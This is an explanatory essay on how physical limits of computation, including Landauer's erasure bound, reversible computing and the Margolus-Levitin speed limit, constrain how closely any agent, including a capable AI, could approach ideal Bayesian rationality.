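# Physical limits of computation and how close any agent could come to ideal rationality

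## Why ideal rationality needs computation, and why computation has physical limits

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, starts from an idealised agent that has consistent beliefs, draws every consequence of them and picks the best plan available. This reasoning is a physical process that takes time and energy, whether in a brain or a machine. Since the 1960s, physicists have worked out how much computation could be done with a given quantity of matter and energy. Their results limit how much any agent can think, and they bear on arguments about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) could become.

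Ideal rationality means believing and choosing as an agent would with unlimited computation. An ideally rational agent makes perfect use of whatever evidence it has, but it does not need to know every fact, such as whether it will rain tomorrow.

### What the ideal agent has to do

The agent's beliefs come in degrees, which philosophers call credences and measure from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most philosophers who model belief this way accept two core rules. The first is that credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, must add up to 1. The second is that when evidence arrives, the agent sets its credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to 0, then multiplies the other credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. Breaking the first rule exposes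 an agent to a sure loss. For example, someone with a credence of 0.75 that a claim is true and 0.30 that it is false will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She spends $105 on the two tickets and collects $100 whether or not the claim is true.

That first rule also demands logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows logically from what one already believes, however long the proof. A truth of logic holds in every possibility, so an agent whose credences add up properly must be certain of it. The statistician Leonard Savage described this problem in 1967, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. He imagined a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more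 than the prize. Savage wondered whether anyone could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would end in paradox, but could not prove it.

Scientists are often in the position of Savage's gambler. In 1915 Einstein worked out that his new theory of gravity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He had no new data, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the calculation rightly made him more confident in his theory. A logically omniscient agent would have gained nothing from the calculation, because it would have seen the connection as soon as it considered the theory.

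Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires so much. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, argues that it does, and that our everyday judgements about who is being rational support the requirement. Dantas (2016), in *Almost Ideal*, doubts that an unlimited reasoner is a good standard for a finite one. A reasoner with instantaneous inference could guess at random until a guess passed, and so solve any problem whose answers it can check, but nobody would recommend this method to a person. In the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's view, a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate already has the information that would reveal it but fails to access it. If he is right, at least part of what separates real agents from the ideal is computation on information they already have. Even without settling what people ought to do, we can use the ideal as a yardstick and ask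 how far any agent must fall below it.

The last part of ideal rationality is choice. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of a plan is an average of utilities weighted by credence:

expected utility of a plan = sum, over all possible states, of (credence in the state × utility of the plan's outcome in that state)

The ideal agent picks the plan for which this sum is highest.

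A driver choosing a route shows why ideal rationality needs computation. She has to cross ten rivers, and at each one she can take the old bridge or go the long way round, so she has 2^10, or 1,024, possible plans. Any of the old bridges may be closed today, so there are also 1,024 possible states of the bridges, and to have coherent beliefs she needs a credence for each. If the radio reports that the third bridge is closed, she must set her credences in the 512 states where it is open to zero and rescale the other 512. Her map, her speed and the current time determine when she would arrive by each route, but she still has to do the arithmetic to work that out from what she knows. To find the best plan when no state has been ruled out, she must calculate a sum of 1,024 products for each of the 1,024 plans, which takes a little over a million multiplications, and an eleventh river would quadruple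 that number.

A driver doesn't need to do this if the bridges close independently of one another and the delays add up, because ten small separate decisions then give the same answer. The amount of computation a problem needs depends heavily on whether it can be split into independent parts like this. Dantas tested two reasoning programs in a simulated cave where a breeze in the neighbouring squares is a sign of a hidden pit. With nine uncertain squares whose probabilities all depended on one another, the program that followed the rules of credence needed a table of 512 lines. When the squares fell into two independent groups, two tables of 32 lines were enough. Across a thousand trials at each cave size, this program's running time grew exponentially as the caves got bigger. The other program, which drew provisional conclusions and withdrew them when it met contrary evidence, scored about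 the same, and its running time grew far more slowly.

### Simon's objection, and whether it applies to machines

Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known objection to this ideal. His 1955 paper, whose background McSweeney gives in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, criticized "economic man", the figure in economic theory who knows his options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. Hertwig and Kozyreva report that Simon thought rational choice theory deserved a place in Platonic heaven but did not fit the real world. He found no evidence that people make, or could make, such calculations when a choice is complex. To work out the best price to hold out for each day, for instance, someone selling a house would need nearly complete knowledge of the odds of every offer on every later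 day. Sellers instead start high, watch the offers come in and adjust. Simon called this satisficing, which means setting a level that counts as good enough, searching, and stopping at the first option that reaches it. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he attributed the departures from the classical model to imperfect knowledge of the options and their consequences, limited computing power, and the lack of any consistent scale for comparing unlike outcomes.

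Although much of this concerns human psychology, Simon thought a good deal of it would also apply to a machine far more capable than any person. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, he wrote that an omniscient being faces no questions of computational efficiency, because it knows the consequences as soon as it has the premises. Everyone else faces these questions, including computers. His example was the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities. The number of tours grows very rapidly as the list gets longer, and he judged that it "simply outraces the capacities of computers, present and prospective."

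"Prospective" was a guess about engineering, and Simon's own figures show both how such guesses age and why the worry survives. In the 1955 paper he estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal sequences. A machine that examined 10^18 sequences a second would get through all of them in about twelve days. But 10^24 sequences over sixteen moves means that each move multiplies the count by roughly thirty. A machine a thousand times faster would therefore see just two moves further in the same twelve days, one by each player. (By looking only for a good move, and not for the best one, Simon got by with fewer than 100 sequences in each of the two positions he tried.)

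Some of Simon's objection has little to do with computing power. Greater speed alone does not give an agent more knowledge of the world or a settled scale for comparing money with friendship. These gaps lie outside ideal rationality as defined here, which takes the agent's evidence and utilities as given. Simon also considered the subtler reply that a clever agent would work out the best amount of thinking to do and then stop. He answered that weighing the cost of further search against its likely benefit is another calculation, which the agent must make in a situation already too complicated for full calculation.

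So only the computational part of the objection could hold for every machine, and its strength depends on how fast and how long a machine could ever run. Physicists have figures for these limits, which Simon lacked.

### Computation as a physical process

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between 0 and 1. Storing one requires a physical object with two distinguishable states, such as a switch. An operation is one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1. Engineers more often count floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step on numbers such as 3.7 and 0.24. One FLOP takes many operations. For example, multiplying two 50-digit binary numbers by the school method requires 2,500 one-digit products, which must then be added together. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^24 is six orders of magnitude more than 10^18.

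Physicists measure energy in joules, and lifting an apple by one metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, just as the driver had 1,024 plans, and they can hold ten bits. The formula is S = k ln W, where S is the entropy, W is the number of states, ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree. Because of the logarithm, entropies add when numbers of states multiply, so twenty switches have over a million settings but only twice the entropy of ten. Dividing S by k ln 2 converts it into bits, so the highest entropy a lump of matter could have also fixes the most information it could store.

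In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd showed that a few constants of nature are enough to set limits even for machines that nobody has designed yet. These are chiefly the speed of light, the strength of gravity and Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. Lloyd called Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer power over the preceding half century, "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and said it would stop at some point. His limits hold for any technology, but they are only upper bounds, and he noted that engineers may never reach them.

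Physics limits the energy needed per step of processing, the number of steps per second, and the total number of steps. By Landauer's principle, erasing a single bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. Quantum mechanics ties the speed of any system to its energy, and Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", an imaginary computer of one kilogram and one litre, could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. An agent also has only so much matter, energy and time, which give it a deliberation budget, the number of operations it can perform for all the thinking it will ever do.

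Avoiding one physical limit on computation does not mean avoiding the others. A computer that never erased anything would avoid Landauer's minimum, but it would still have a maximum speed, so it could perform only a finite number of operations in a finite time.

### Three distances and two arguments

People who argue from these ceilings can easily mix up three different distances.

One gap is between human thought and the physical limits of computation. It measures how far any thinker could surpass us, whether or not anyone knows how to build such a thinker.

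Present machines fall short of the physical limits for engineering reasons. Lloyd gave two reasons why the laptops of his day fell so far short of his imaginary one. Nearly all of a laptop's energy is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing, and those laptops used billions of electrons to register each bit when a single particle could do it. Better chips bring machines closer to the limits, but not humans.

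Finally, even an agent that reached these physical limits would fall short of ideal rationality. Savage's example of a bet on a digit of π shows why. The ideal agent is certain of every digit, but the digits never end, so an agent with finite computing resources must leave some uncomputed. Dantas argues more generally that, under some standard systems of logic, a finite reasoner can only approach maximum rationality as the limit of an endless chain of reasoning. How much this matters in practice is a separate question, since few decisions depend on remote digits of π. The harder cases are ordinary-looking problems in which each added choice doubles the number of possible plans.

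A machine could therefore think a million times faster than any human and still be far below the physical limits of computation, and it could fall short of ideal rationality even if it reached them.

Two opposed arguments about AI use these distances. According to the first, fears of superhuman AI are unfounded because people fear a machine that foresees everything and always finds the best plan, and no physical device could do the necessary computing. This argument relies on the distance between the ceilings and the ideal, and it works only if a machine has to come close to the ideal before it can be dangerous.

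The opposite argument is that the limits do not matter, because they are so far above human thought that a machine could far surpass people without coming near the limits. This argument depends on the size of the gap between human thought and the limits. It also assumes that someone can build machines that compute far more than humans do, and that more computation keeps improving decisions. Physics alone does not establish either assumption.

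## The energy cost of erasing information

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, studied how little energy a computer could use and found a minimum for steps that destroy information. His result, now called Landauer's principle, is that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

### From two states to one

A small particle can store one bit by sitting in either of two neighbouring hollows with a ridge between them. The left hollow stands for 0 and the right hollow for 1. The ridge is high enough that the jostling of nearby molecules almost never throws the particle across. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0 by a procedure that works the same way whatever the bit held before.

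Before the reset, the particle is equally likely to be in either hollow. The memory has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. After the reset it has only one possible state, and its entropy is k ln 1, which is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore

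Q/T ≥ k ln 2, which gives Q ≥ kT ln 2.

Physicists measure T in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero, and usually take room temperature as 300 kelvins. The minimum is then 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses the same figure as a benchmark for how efficiently a machine could learn, and describes it as far beyond current hardware.

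Charles Bennett, who worked with Landauer at IBM, explains the energy cost of erasure through the laws of motion. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), he points out that these laws never merge two states of a closed system into one. If the memory ends up in the same state whether it began as 0 or 1, the difference must remain somewhere else, usually as heat in the motion of the surrounding molecules, though another kind of disorder in the surroundings would also do.

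Ordinary computers destroy information at nearly every step. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs, so it does not determine the input. If the four possible inputs are equally likely, two bits of information go in and only 0.81 bits come out. The gate loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, so it has no such minimum.

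The minimum energy is proportional to temperature, so a memory at 4 kelvins could erase a bit for about 4 × 10^-23 joules, 75 times less than at a room temperature of 300 kelvins. But a machine on a warm planet needs a refrigerator to stay that cold. Even a perfect refrigerator must do work to move heat from the memory to the room, and if the memory releases heat Q, the room receives at least Q × (300/4). This exactly cancels the factor of 75, so the room still receives at least kT ln 2 per bit, where T is the room's temperature. Cooling lowers the total minimum only if the surroundings are cold too, as they are in deep space or would be in a much older universe.

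Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory that operates at −269 °C and flips a bit using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy. Its makers claim it is a million times more energy-efficient than today's chips. Counting the energy used for cooling would reduce that advantage to about 13,000-fold with a perfect refrigerator, and further with a real one.

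### Measuring the heat of one bit

For about fifty years nobody could test the principle on a single bit, because no instrument could measure so little heat. Physicists then learned to calculate the heat from a particle's recorded path and the known forces on it.

Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, built almost exactly the memory described above. They held a glass bead two micrometres wide in water using a laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second, creating two hollows with a ridge between them. At full laser power, the bead would have stayed in its hollow for about 3,000 seconds on average. To erase the bit, they lowered the ridge over one second, moved the water cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the chosen side, and then raised the ridge again. A camera recorded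 the bead's position about 500 times a second. Averaged over more than 600 cycles, the heat released fell towards kT ln 2 as the cycles became longer. Single cycles sometimes released less than this minimum, or even absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules pushed the bead towards the chosen side.

The bead did not always end up on the chosen side. An erasure procedure that sometimes fails destroys less information, so the minimum heat it must release is lower. In one set of 40-second runs, only about 80% succeeded. The minimum for that success rate is 0.19 kT, and the bead released 0.26 kT on average. To estimate the heat released by full erasure, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, therefore counted only the runs in which the bead ended on the correct side. They extrapolated these results to infinitely slow erasure and got 0.72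 kT, compared with a predicted 0.69 kT.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer removed the need for this correction in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014). They used a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide and created the hollows with software. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer located the particle in a camera image, calculated the force it would feel in a landscape with two hollows, and applied that force with electrodes. This let them make the ridge between the hollows high enough for every erasure to succeed. In the slow limit, erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work.

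The team also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the ridge in the same way but did not tilt the landscape. The particle could end up on either side, so the memory had two possible states before and after. In the slow limit this took only 0.05 kT. Because moving the ridge takes so little energy by itself, the control is strong evidence that erasure requires energy because it reduces two states to one.

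The figure of kT ln 2 assumes that the two hollows are equally wide. Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2016), in *Erasure without work in an asymmetric, double-well potential*, made them unequal and found that the average work to erase could fall below kT ln 2. Resetting the particle into the wider hollow gives it more room to move, which offsets part of the entropy lost. But forcing it back into the narrow hollow to write the other value takes extra work, so a full cycle of writing and erasing saves no work.

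A more general form of the principle relates the entropy change of any system to the energy it passes to its surroundings. *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Physics* in 2025) tested this form with two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms. The team trapped the clouds side by side, linked so that atoms could pass between them, then cut the link within about two milliseconds and let the clouds evolve for up to 65 milliseconds. They released the clouds, photographed how they interfered, and used the images to reconstruct their combined state. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment, and the exchange of entropy and energy between the two matched the theory. The experiment did not reset a bit, so it supports the relation between entropy and energy behind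 Landauer's principle but does not measure the energy needed for erasure. Jens Eisert, who led the theory group, calls the principle "already a valid theorem" in TU Wien's *The Quantum Physics of Forgetting Information*, and considers the work valuable for what it reveals beyond the principle.

### Why fast erasure costs more

All these experiments approached the minimum only when they ran slowly. In the first test, the bead released about 1.5 kT of heat when the push lasted 10 seconds and about 0.9 kT when it lasted 40 seconds.

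Erasing information faster produces more heat because of friction. Dragging a particle a distance d through a fluid in time t requires a speed of d/t. The drag is proportional to that speed, and the heat is the drag multiplied by the distance, so the extra heat is proportional to d²/t and doubles when the time is halved.

Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, worked out how well the best possible procedure could do. For a particle with strong friction, the least work W needed to erase a bit in time t satisfies

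ln 2 + V/(2Dt) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2V/(Dt).

Here V is the variance of the particle's starting position, which measures how far apart the hollows are, and D measures how quickly the particle diffuses. In the 2014 experiment the hollows were five micrometres apart, so V was about 6 square micrometres, and D was 1.7 square micrometres per second. The best one-second erasure in that trap would have used between about 2.5 and 8 kT of energy, and the best 100-second erasure at most 0.77 kT. The lower bound applies to very fast erasures, which release less heat by pushing the particle only just past the ridge and leaving it to settle afterwards. This halves the average distance the particle travels and cuts the extra heat to a quarter. The real experiments used roughly three to six times as much extra energy as the optimum.

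In this formula, the extra heat is proportional to the square of the distance between the hollows, so placing them a thousand times closer together would cut it a million-fold for the same drag and time. Friction also varies between devices. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a tiny springy beam that vibrates about 1,090 times a second in air, with much less friction than a bead in water. Erasure with this beam can come within 1% of the Landauer minimum in about a fifth of a second.

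When the team erased a bit in less than about two milliseconds, the beam had no time to pass its heat to the air, so it heated up like air compressed quickly in a bicycle pump. Without friction, such a fast compression takes kT of work on average instead of 0.69 kT. The team trained a neural network to design erasure procedures for this range. For erasures lasting a single vibration, the learned procedure took a quarter as much work as the standard one. The extra work needed for fast erasure thus depends on the device and the procedure, and better engineering can reduce it.

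### Computing without erasing

If erasure is the only operation that must dissipate a minimum amount of energy, a computer could avoid this loss by never erasing anything. Every step would then have to be logically reversible, meaning that its output determines its input. Copying a bit onto a blank one is reversible because subtracting the original from the copy restores the blank. An AND gate becomes reversible if it keeps both inputs and writes its answer on a third, blank bit.

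A machine that keeps everything soon fills its memory with intermediate results, and clearing them would ordinarily mean erasing them. In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), Bennett showed how to avoid this erasure in three stages. The machine first computes the answer and keeps a record of every step. It then copies the answer onto blank memory. Finally, it runs the computation backwards, which returns each recorded bit to its original blank state and leaves only the input and the answer.

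When multiplying two 50-digit binary numbers, an ordinary computer would discard the 2,500 one-digit products along the way. A reversible computer would store them all, add them up, copy the result, and then undo the additions and the products one at a time. This takes about twice as many steps, plus the copying, and needs room for at least 2,500 intermediate bits.

Memory is the more serious problem, since a record of 10^15 steps would need an enormous amount of it. In 1989 Bennett published a method that uses less memory but takes more time. The machine divides the computation into segments and saves its full state, called a checkpoint, at the end of each one. It then clears old checkpoints by running earlier segments backwards, and recomputes them when it needs them again. For a computation of 1,024 segments, the choices include the following.

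| How the machine groups the segments | Segment runs, forwards and backwards | Most checkpoints stored at once |
|---|---:|---:|
| One group of 1,024 | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| 32 groups of 32 | 3,969 | 63 |
| Ten levels of halving | 59,049 | 11 |

Grouping by 32 takes about twice as long as keeping every checkpoint but needs only a sixteenth of the memory. Bennett concludes that a reversible version "need not use much more time or memory" than the original. Michael Frank, an expert on reversible computing who was then at Sandia National Laboratories, was more guarded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020). He said that some tasks, such as simulating a reversible physical system, have no substantial overhead, but others do. He added that researchers had studied the question very little. He thought a good machine would be only as reversible as the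 energy savings justify.

Reversible machines also lose energy to friction. In most designs the heat per step is proportional to speed, so a machine that runs ten times slower releases a tenth of the heat at each step. Running slowly suits work that can be split among many processors, as Quanta Magazine (2025) explains with AI as the main example. Ten chips at a tenth of the speed do as much work in total as one chip at full speed, and they release a tenth of the heat. But the saving requires a lot of hardware. If the power supply is fixed, total output in these designs grows only with the square root of the number of chips, so a hundred times as many chips would do ten times as much computing.

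Some theoretical designs avoid even this energy loss. In a "ballistic" computer, imaginary billiard balls compute by colliding without friction at constant speed. It would need perfect isolation from heat and noise. Real hardware makes errors, and correcting a random error requires erasing information about what went wrong, which releases heat under Landauer's principle. Bennett described the study of this trade-off between errors and heat as still at an early stage. Frank knew of no fundamental limit on how far engineers could reduce heat at a given speed, but he thought one might exist.

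### Energy-recovering chips

Reversible hardware has begun to save energy in working chips, though only by small factors. A conventional chip charges a wire to represent a 1, then loses the stored energy as heat. An "adiabatic" chip raises and lowers its voltages gradually, so much of the energy returns to the supply to be reused.

The London startup Vaire Computing tested such a chip, Ice River, in 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares its circuit to a pendulum and reports that the power supply that recovers the energy is on the chip. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, the chip ran at 500 million cycles a second and had an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. If the factor is the ratio of energy use without recovery to energy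 use with it, the adder saved 29%, which is consistent with the figure of around 30% in TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*.

Raghav (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, measured larger savings on a more specialised chip, which used on average 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than an equivalent conventional design. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a circuit design that would lose about a thirtieth of its energy in each clock cycle and reuse the rest.

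These savings require extra circuitry and slower operation. *RENESIS* (2026) presents a design tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones and compares the energy recovered with the extra wires, the leftover outputs and the work of uncomputing them. The paper estimates that speed trades for energy roughly one for one, and recommends the approach for repetitive tasks that keep the hardware busy. FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could become up to 4,000 times more efficient than conventional ones. The measured savings are still hundreds of times smaller. FirstPrinciples also says that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

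### Norton's objections

The philosopher of physics John Norton has disputed Landauer's principle and the case for reversible computing since the late 1990s. The dispute began with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so appears to break the second law. Many physicists answer that the demon must eventually erase its memory, which uses at least as much energy as the sorting gained. John Earman and Norton replied that if the demon is subject to the second law, the law already rules out its success, and no principle about information is needed. If the demon is not subject to the law, a principle derived from that law cannot rule it out. Bennett grants that this objection has some merit, but thinks the principle is still useful because it shows where energy must be dissipated. Earlier physicists had wrongly supposed that every measurement or logical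 step must dissipate about kT. The objection does little to weaken the limit on real computers, which presumably obey the second law.

Norton's 2005 paper *Eaters of the Lotus* disputes the derivation itself. A stored bit is either 0 or 1, even if nobody knows which, because the particle sits in one hollow and cannot move to the other. Norton argues that it is therefore wrong to assign the memory the entropy of a particle free to move between both hollows. In the standard procedure, the particle gains that freedom only when someone lowers the ridge, and he sees no proof that every method of erasure must include this step.

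Bennett agrees that a bit whose value follows from the computer's input has no entropy to lose, but he concludes that erasing it still releases heat. A device that can reset either value must at some point remove the barrier between the two, which suddenly gives the particle twice as much room. This raises the entropy by k ln 2 without yielding any useful work, as happens when a gas leaks into an empty chamber. Squeezing the particle back into one hollow then sends that entropy into the surroundings as heat. Erasing random data is less wasteful, because the entropy that reaches the surroundings was already in the data. A computer can avoid the waste with known data by uncomputing it instead of erasing it.

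Earman and Norton also proposed a way to erase information without using energy. Their demon checks which half of a box holds a single molecule, then follows one of two separate programs depending on the result. Each program extracts work from the molecule and ends by returning the demon's memory to "left". Since each program deals with a known value, neither seems to erase anything. Bennett replies that both programs lead back to the same first instruction. At that point two histories merge into one state, which requires as much energy as an explicit erasure.

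James Ladyman and three co-authors offered a more general proof in 2007. If a device could reset a random bit using less than kT ln 2 of work, one could use the bit to record which half of a box holds a molecule, let the molecule push a piston to gain kT ln 2 of work, and then reset the bit using less work than was gained. The cycle would turn heat from the surroundings into work with no other effect, which the second law forbids. In *Waiting for Landauer* (2011), Norton objected that the steps allowed in the proof could also be combined to erase a bit without dissipation. Ladyman and Katie Robertson answered in 2013 that the allowed steps cannot be combined this way, and that Norton had not shown that any of them breaks the second law.

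Norton's most important argument about reversible computing concerns the random motion of molecules. A process with no driving force is as likely to drift backwards as forwards. He argues that making it finish with odds of r to 1 creates at least k ln r of entropy. A 95% chance of completion means odds of 19 to 1, which requires creating about 2.9k of entropy, more than four times the k ln 2 for erasing a bit. If every step of a molecular-scale computer had to create this much entropy, reversible computing could not get below Landauer's minimum.

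The experiments do not fully answer Norton's argument, which is largely about the energy needed to control the process. The control run of Jun and colleagues took almost no work, and *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which moving electric charge without erasing information released much less heat than kT ln 2. But Jun's team deliberately did not count the energy used by the camera, the computer and the electrodes.

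A better reply is that a machine need not meet Norton's minimum separately for every step. The minimum depends on the odds of completion and does not grow with the number of bits involved, so one clock that drives a billion gates together could spread the dissipation over all of them. Bennett's "Brownian" computers, which drift at random along a chain of reversible steps with at most a weak push forwards, suggest another way. A machine that wanders freely among n equally likely stages gains entropy of only k ln n, which is about 28k for a trillion steps. Norton is right that this is not zero and that such a machine does not run reversibly in the strict sense. The dissipation per step is still tiny, although a machine with no push at all would take on the order of n² random moves to get through n stages.

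Even if Norton is right, his objections would not let an agent deliberate more in practice. His doubts about the derivation leave open whether someone could erase a bit using less than kT ln 2 of energy, but his argument about random motion implies that completing any process at the molecular scale takes more than that.

### Erasures per joule and steps without a price

An agent with energy E and surroundings at temperature T can erase at most E/(kT ln 2) bits. At room temperature, one kilowatt-hour is enough to erase about 10^27 bits. The limit assumes that the agent reuses its memory. Takahashi and Hayashi point out that an agent with an unlimited supply of blank memory could keep recording new information with almost no heat, but that blank memory is itself a resource that someone has to prepare. An agent with finite memory can put off erasing only until the memory is full.

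In a reversible machine, most of the unavoidable energy use comes from erasing old observations to make room for new ones and from removing random errors, rather than from reasoning. At room temperature, erasing a billion bits of observations every second would take at least 3 × 10^-12 watts, which is negligible.

Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for the reasoning in between if every step is reversible. A machine could take a trillion such steps, uncompute its intermediate results and erase a 1,000-bit answer, and it would only have to dissipate the minimum energy for erasing 1,000 bits. The principle therefore does not limit how many reversible steps an agent can take with a given amount of energy. That number depends on how fast matter can change from one state to another and on how long the machine lasts.

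## The most operations per second that matter can perform

How fast matter can change from one state to another depends on its energy. Dividing an energy E by Planck's constant, h (6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds), gives a rate, which suggests that a machine with energy E can take roughly E/h steps per second. This estimate is close to the accepted limit, although an early argument for it was wrong and physicists still disagree about what the limit restricts.

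### Bremermann's conjecture

Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, conjectured in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that no system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. He included the power supply in the mass, and he used "processing" to mean sending a bit along a channel inside the machine, for example from the memory to the arithmetic unit.

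He began with Einstein's equation E = mc², where m is mass and c is the speed of light. A machine of mass m has at most this much energy for representing information. A gram has 9 × 10^13 joules.

The machine must also read its bits, and Bremermann supposed that it does so by measuring energies. If it can only distinguish energies that differ by at least ΔE, a single component with energy up to E has about E/ΔE readable levels. With a thousand levels, that component stores about ten bits. Dividing the same energy among a thousand components, each with energy 0 or ΔE, lets the machine store a thousand bits, one per component. It can therefore read at most E/ΔE bits at once.

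To find the smallest possible ΔE, Bremermann used Heisenberg's uncertainty relation for energy and time, ΔE × Δt ≥ h. He took it to mean that a measurement lasting Δt cannot determine an energy more finely than h/Δt. The number of bits a machine can read in time Δt is then at most

mc²/ΔE = (mc²/h) × Δt.

This comes to mc²/h bits per second, or 1.4 × 10^47 for one gram, which he rounded up.

Bremermann called the result a conjecture and wrote that his argument did not cover every ramification of the problem. He thought the figure was generous, because some of the mass has to serve as measuring apparatus and because unreliable measurements force a machine to repeat itself. He also left out noise from heat. When people complained that the limit was imprecise, he answered that it was valuable because it applied to every machine, however it was built.

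The more serious problem is that he read the uncertainty relation as setting a minimum time for an accurate energy measurement. Lloyd notes that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had refuted this idea. Their paper appeared in 1961, a year before Bremermann's. *Quantum speed limits* (Deffner and Campbell, 2017) traces the correct reading to Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm in 1945. On their reading, the relation limits how quickly a system can change, whether or not anyone measures it. A system whose energy has a standard deviation of ΔE needs a time of at least πħ/2ΔE to reach a state that a measurement could distinguish with certainty from its initial state, where ħ is h/2π, or 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

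Critics also pointed out that different states can have the same energy, so counting energy levels can miss some of the states available for storing information. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein objected to how Bremermann connected his limit with the theory of noisy communication channels, but later derived a similar limit in a different way.

### The Margolus-Levitin theorem

Mandelstam and Tamm's result does not give a maximum speed for a machine with a fixed average energy, because the spread in its energy can be much larger than the average. For example, a system with a one-in-a-million chance of having a million joules, and otherwise none, has an average energy of one joule but a spread of about 1,000 joules.

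In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved a limit that depends only on the average. If a system's average energy is E above the lowest energy it can have, the time t it needs to reach a fully distinguishable state satisfies

t ≥ πħ/2E.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels E_1, E_2 and so on, with probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on. Each level contributes something like a clock hand that turns at a rate of E_n/ħ radians per second. To compare the state at time t with the starting state, one adds up the horizontal and vertical positions of the hands, weighted by probability:

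A = sum of p_n cos(E_n t/ħ) and B = sum of p_n sin(E_n t/ħ).

The two states are fully distinguishable only if A and B are both zero. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting E_n t/ħ in place of x, multiplying by p_n and adding up over all the levels gives

A ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ + B).

When A and B are zero, this becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, which rearranges to the theorem.

A NOT gate can reach this minimum. Lloyd works through the case of a qubit, a quantum system that can be in the state 0, the state 1 or a combination of them. A suitable field gives the qubit two energy levels, "low" at energy 0 and "high" at energy 2E, such that

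state 0 = (low + high)/√2 and state 1 = (low − high)/√2.

In either state, the qubit is equally likely to have energy 0 or 2E, so its average energy is E. The hand for the low level stands still while the hand for the high level turns at 2E/ħ radians per second. Half a turn, or π radians, changes the plus sign to a minus sign and the 0 to a 1. This takes π/(2E/ħ) = πħ/2E, exactly the minimum. If E is one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), about the energy of a strong chemical bond, the flip takes 10^-15 seconds.

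Quantum computers already work at this limit if E counts only the energy of the interaction that performs the gate. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) uses this limit to infer a gate's energy from its duration. For example, flipping one qubit in 32 nanoseconds requires at least 5 × 10^-27 joules.

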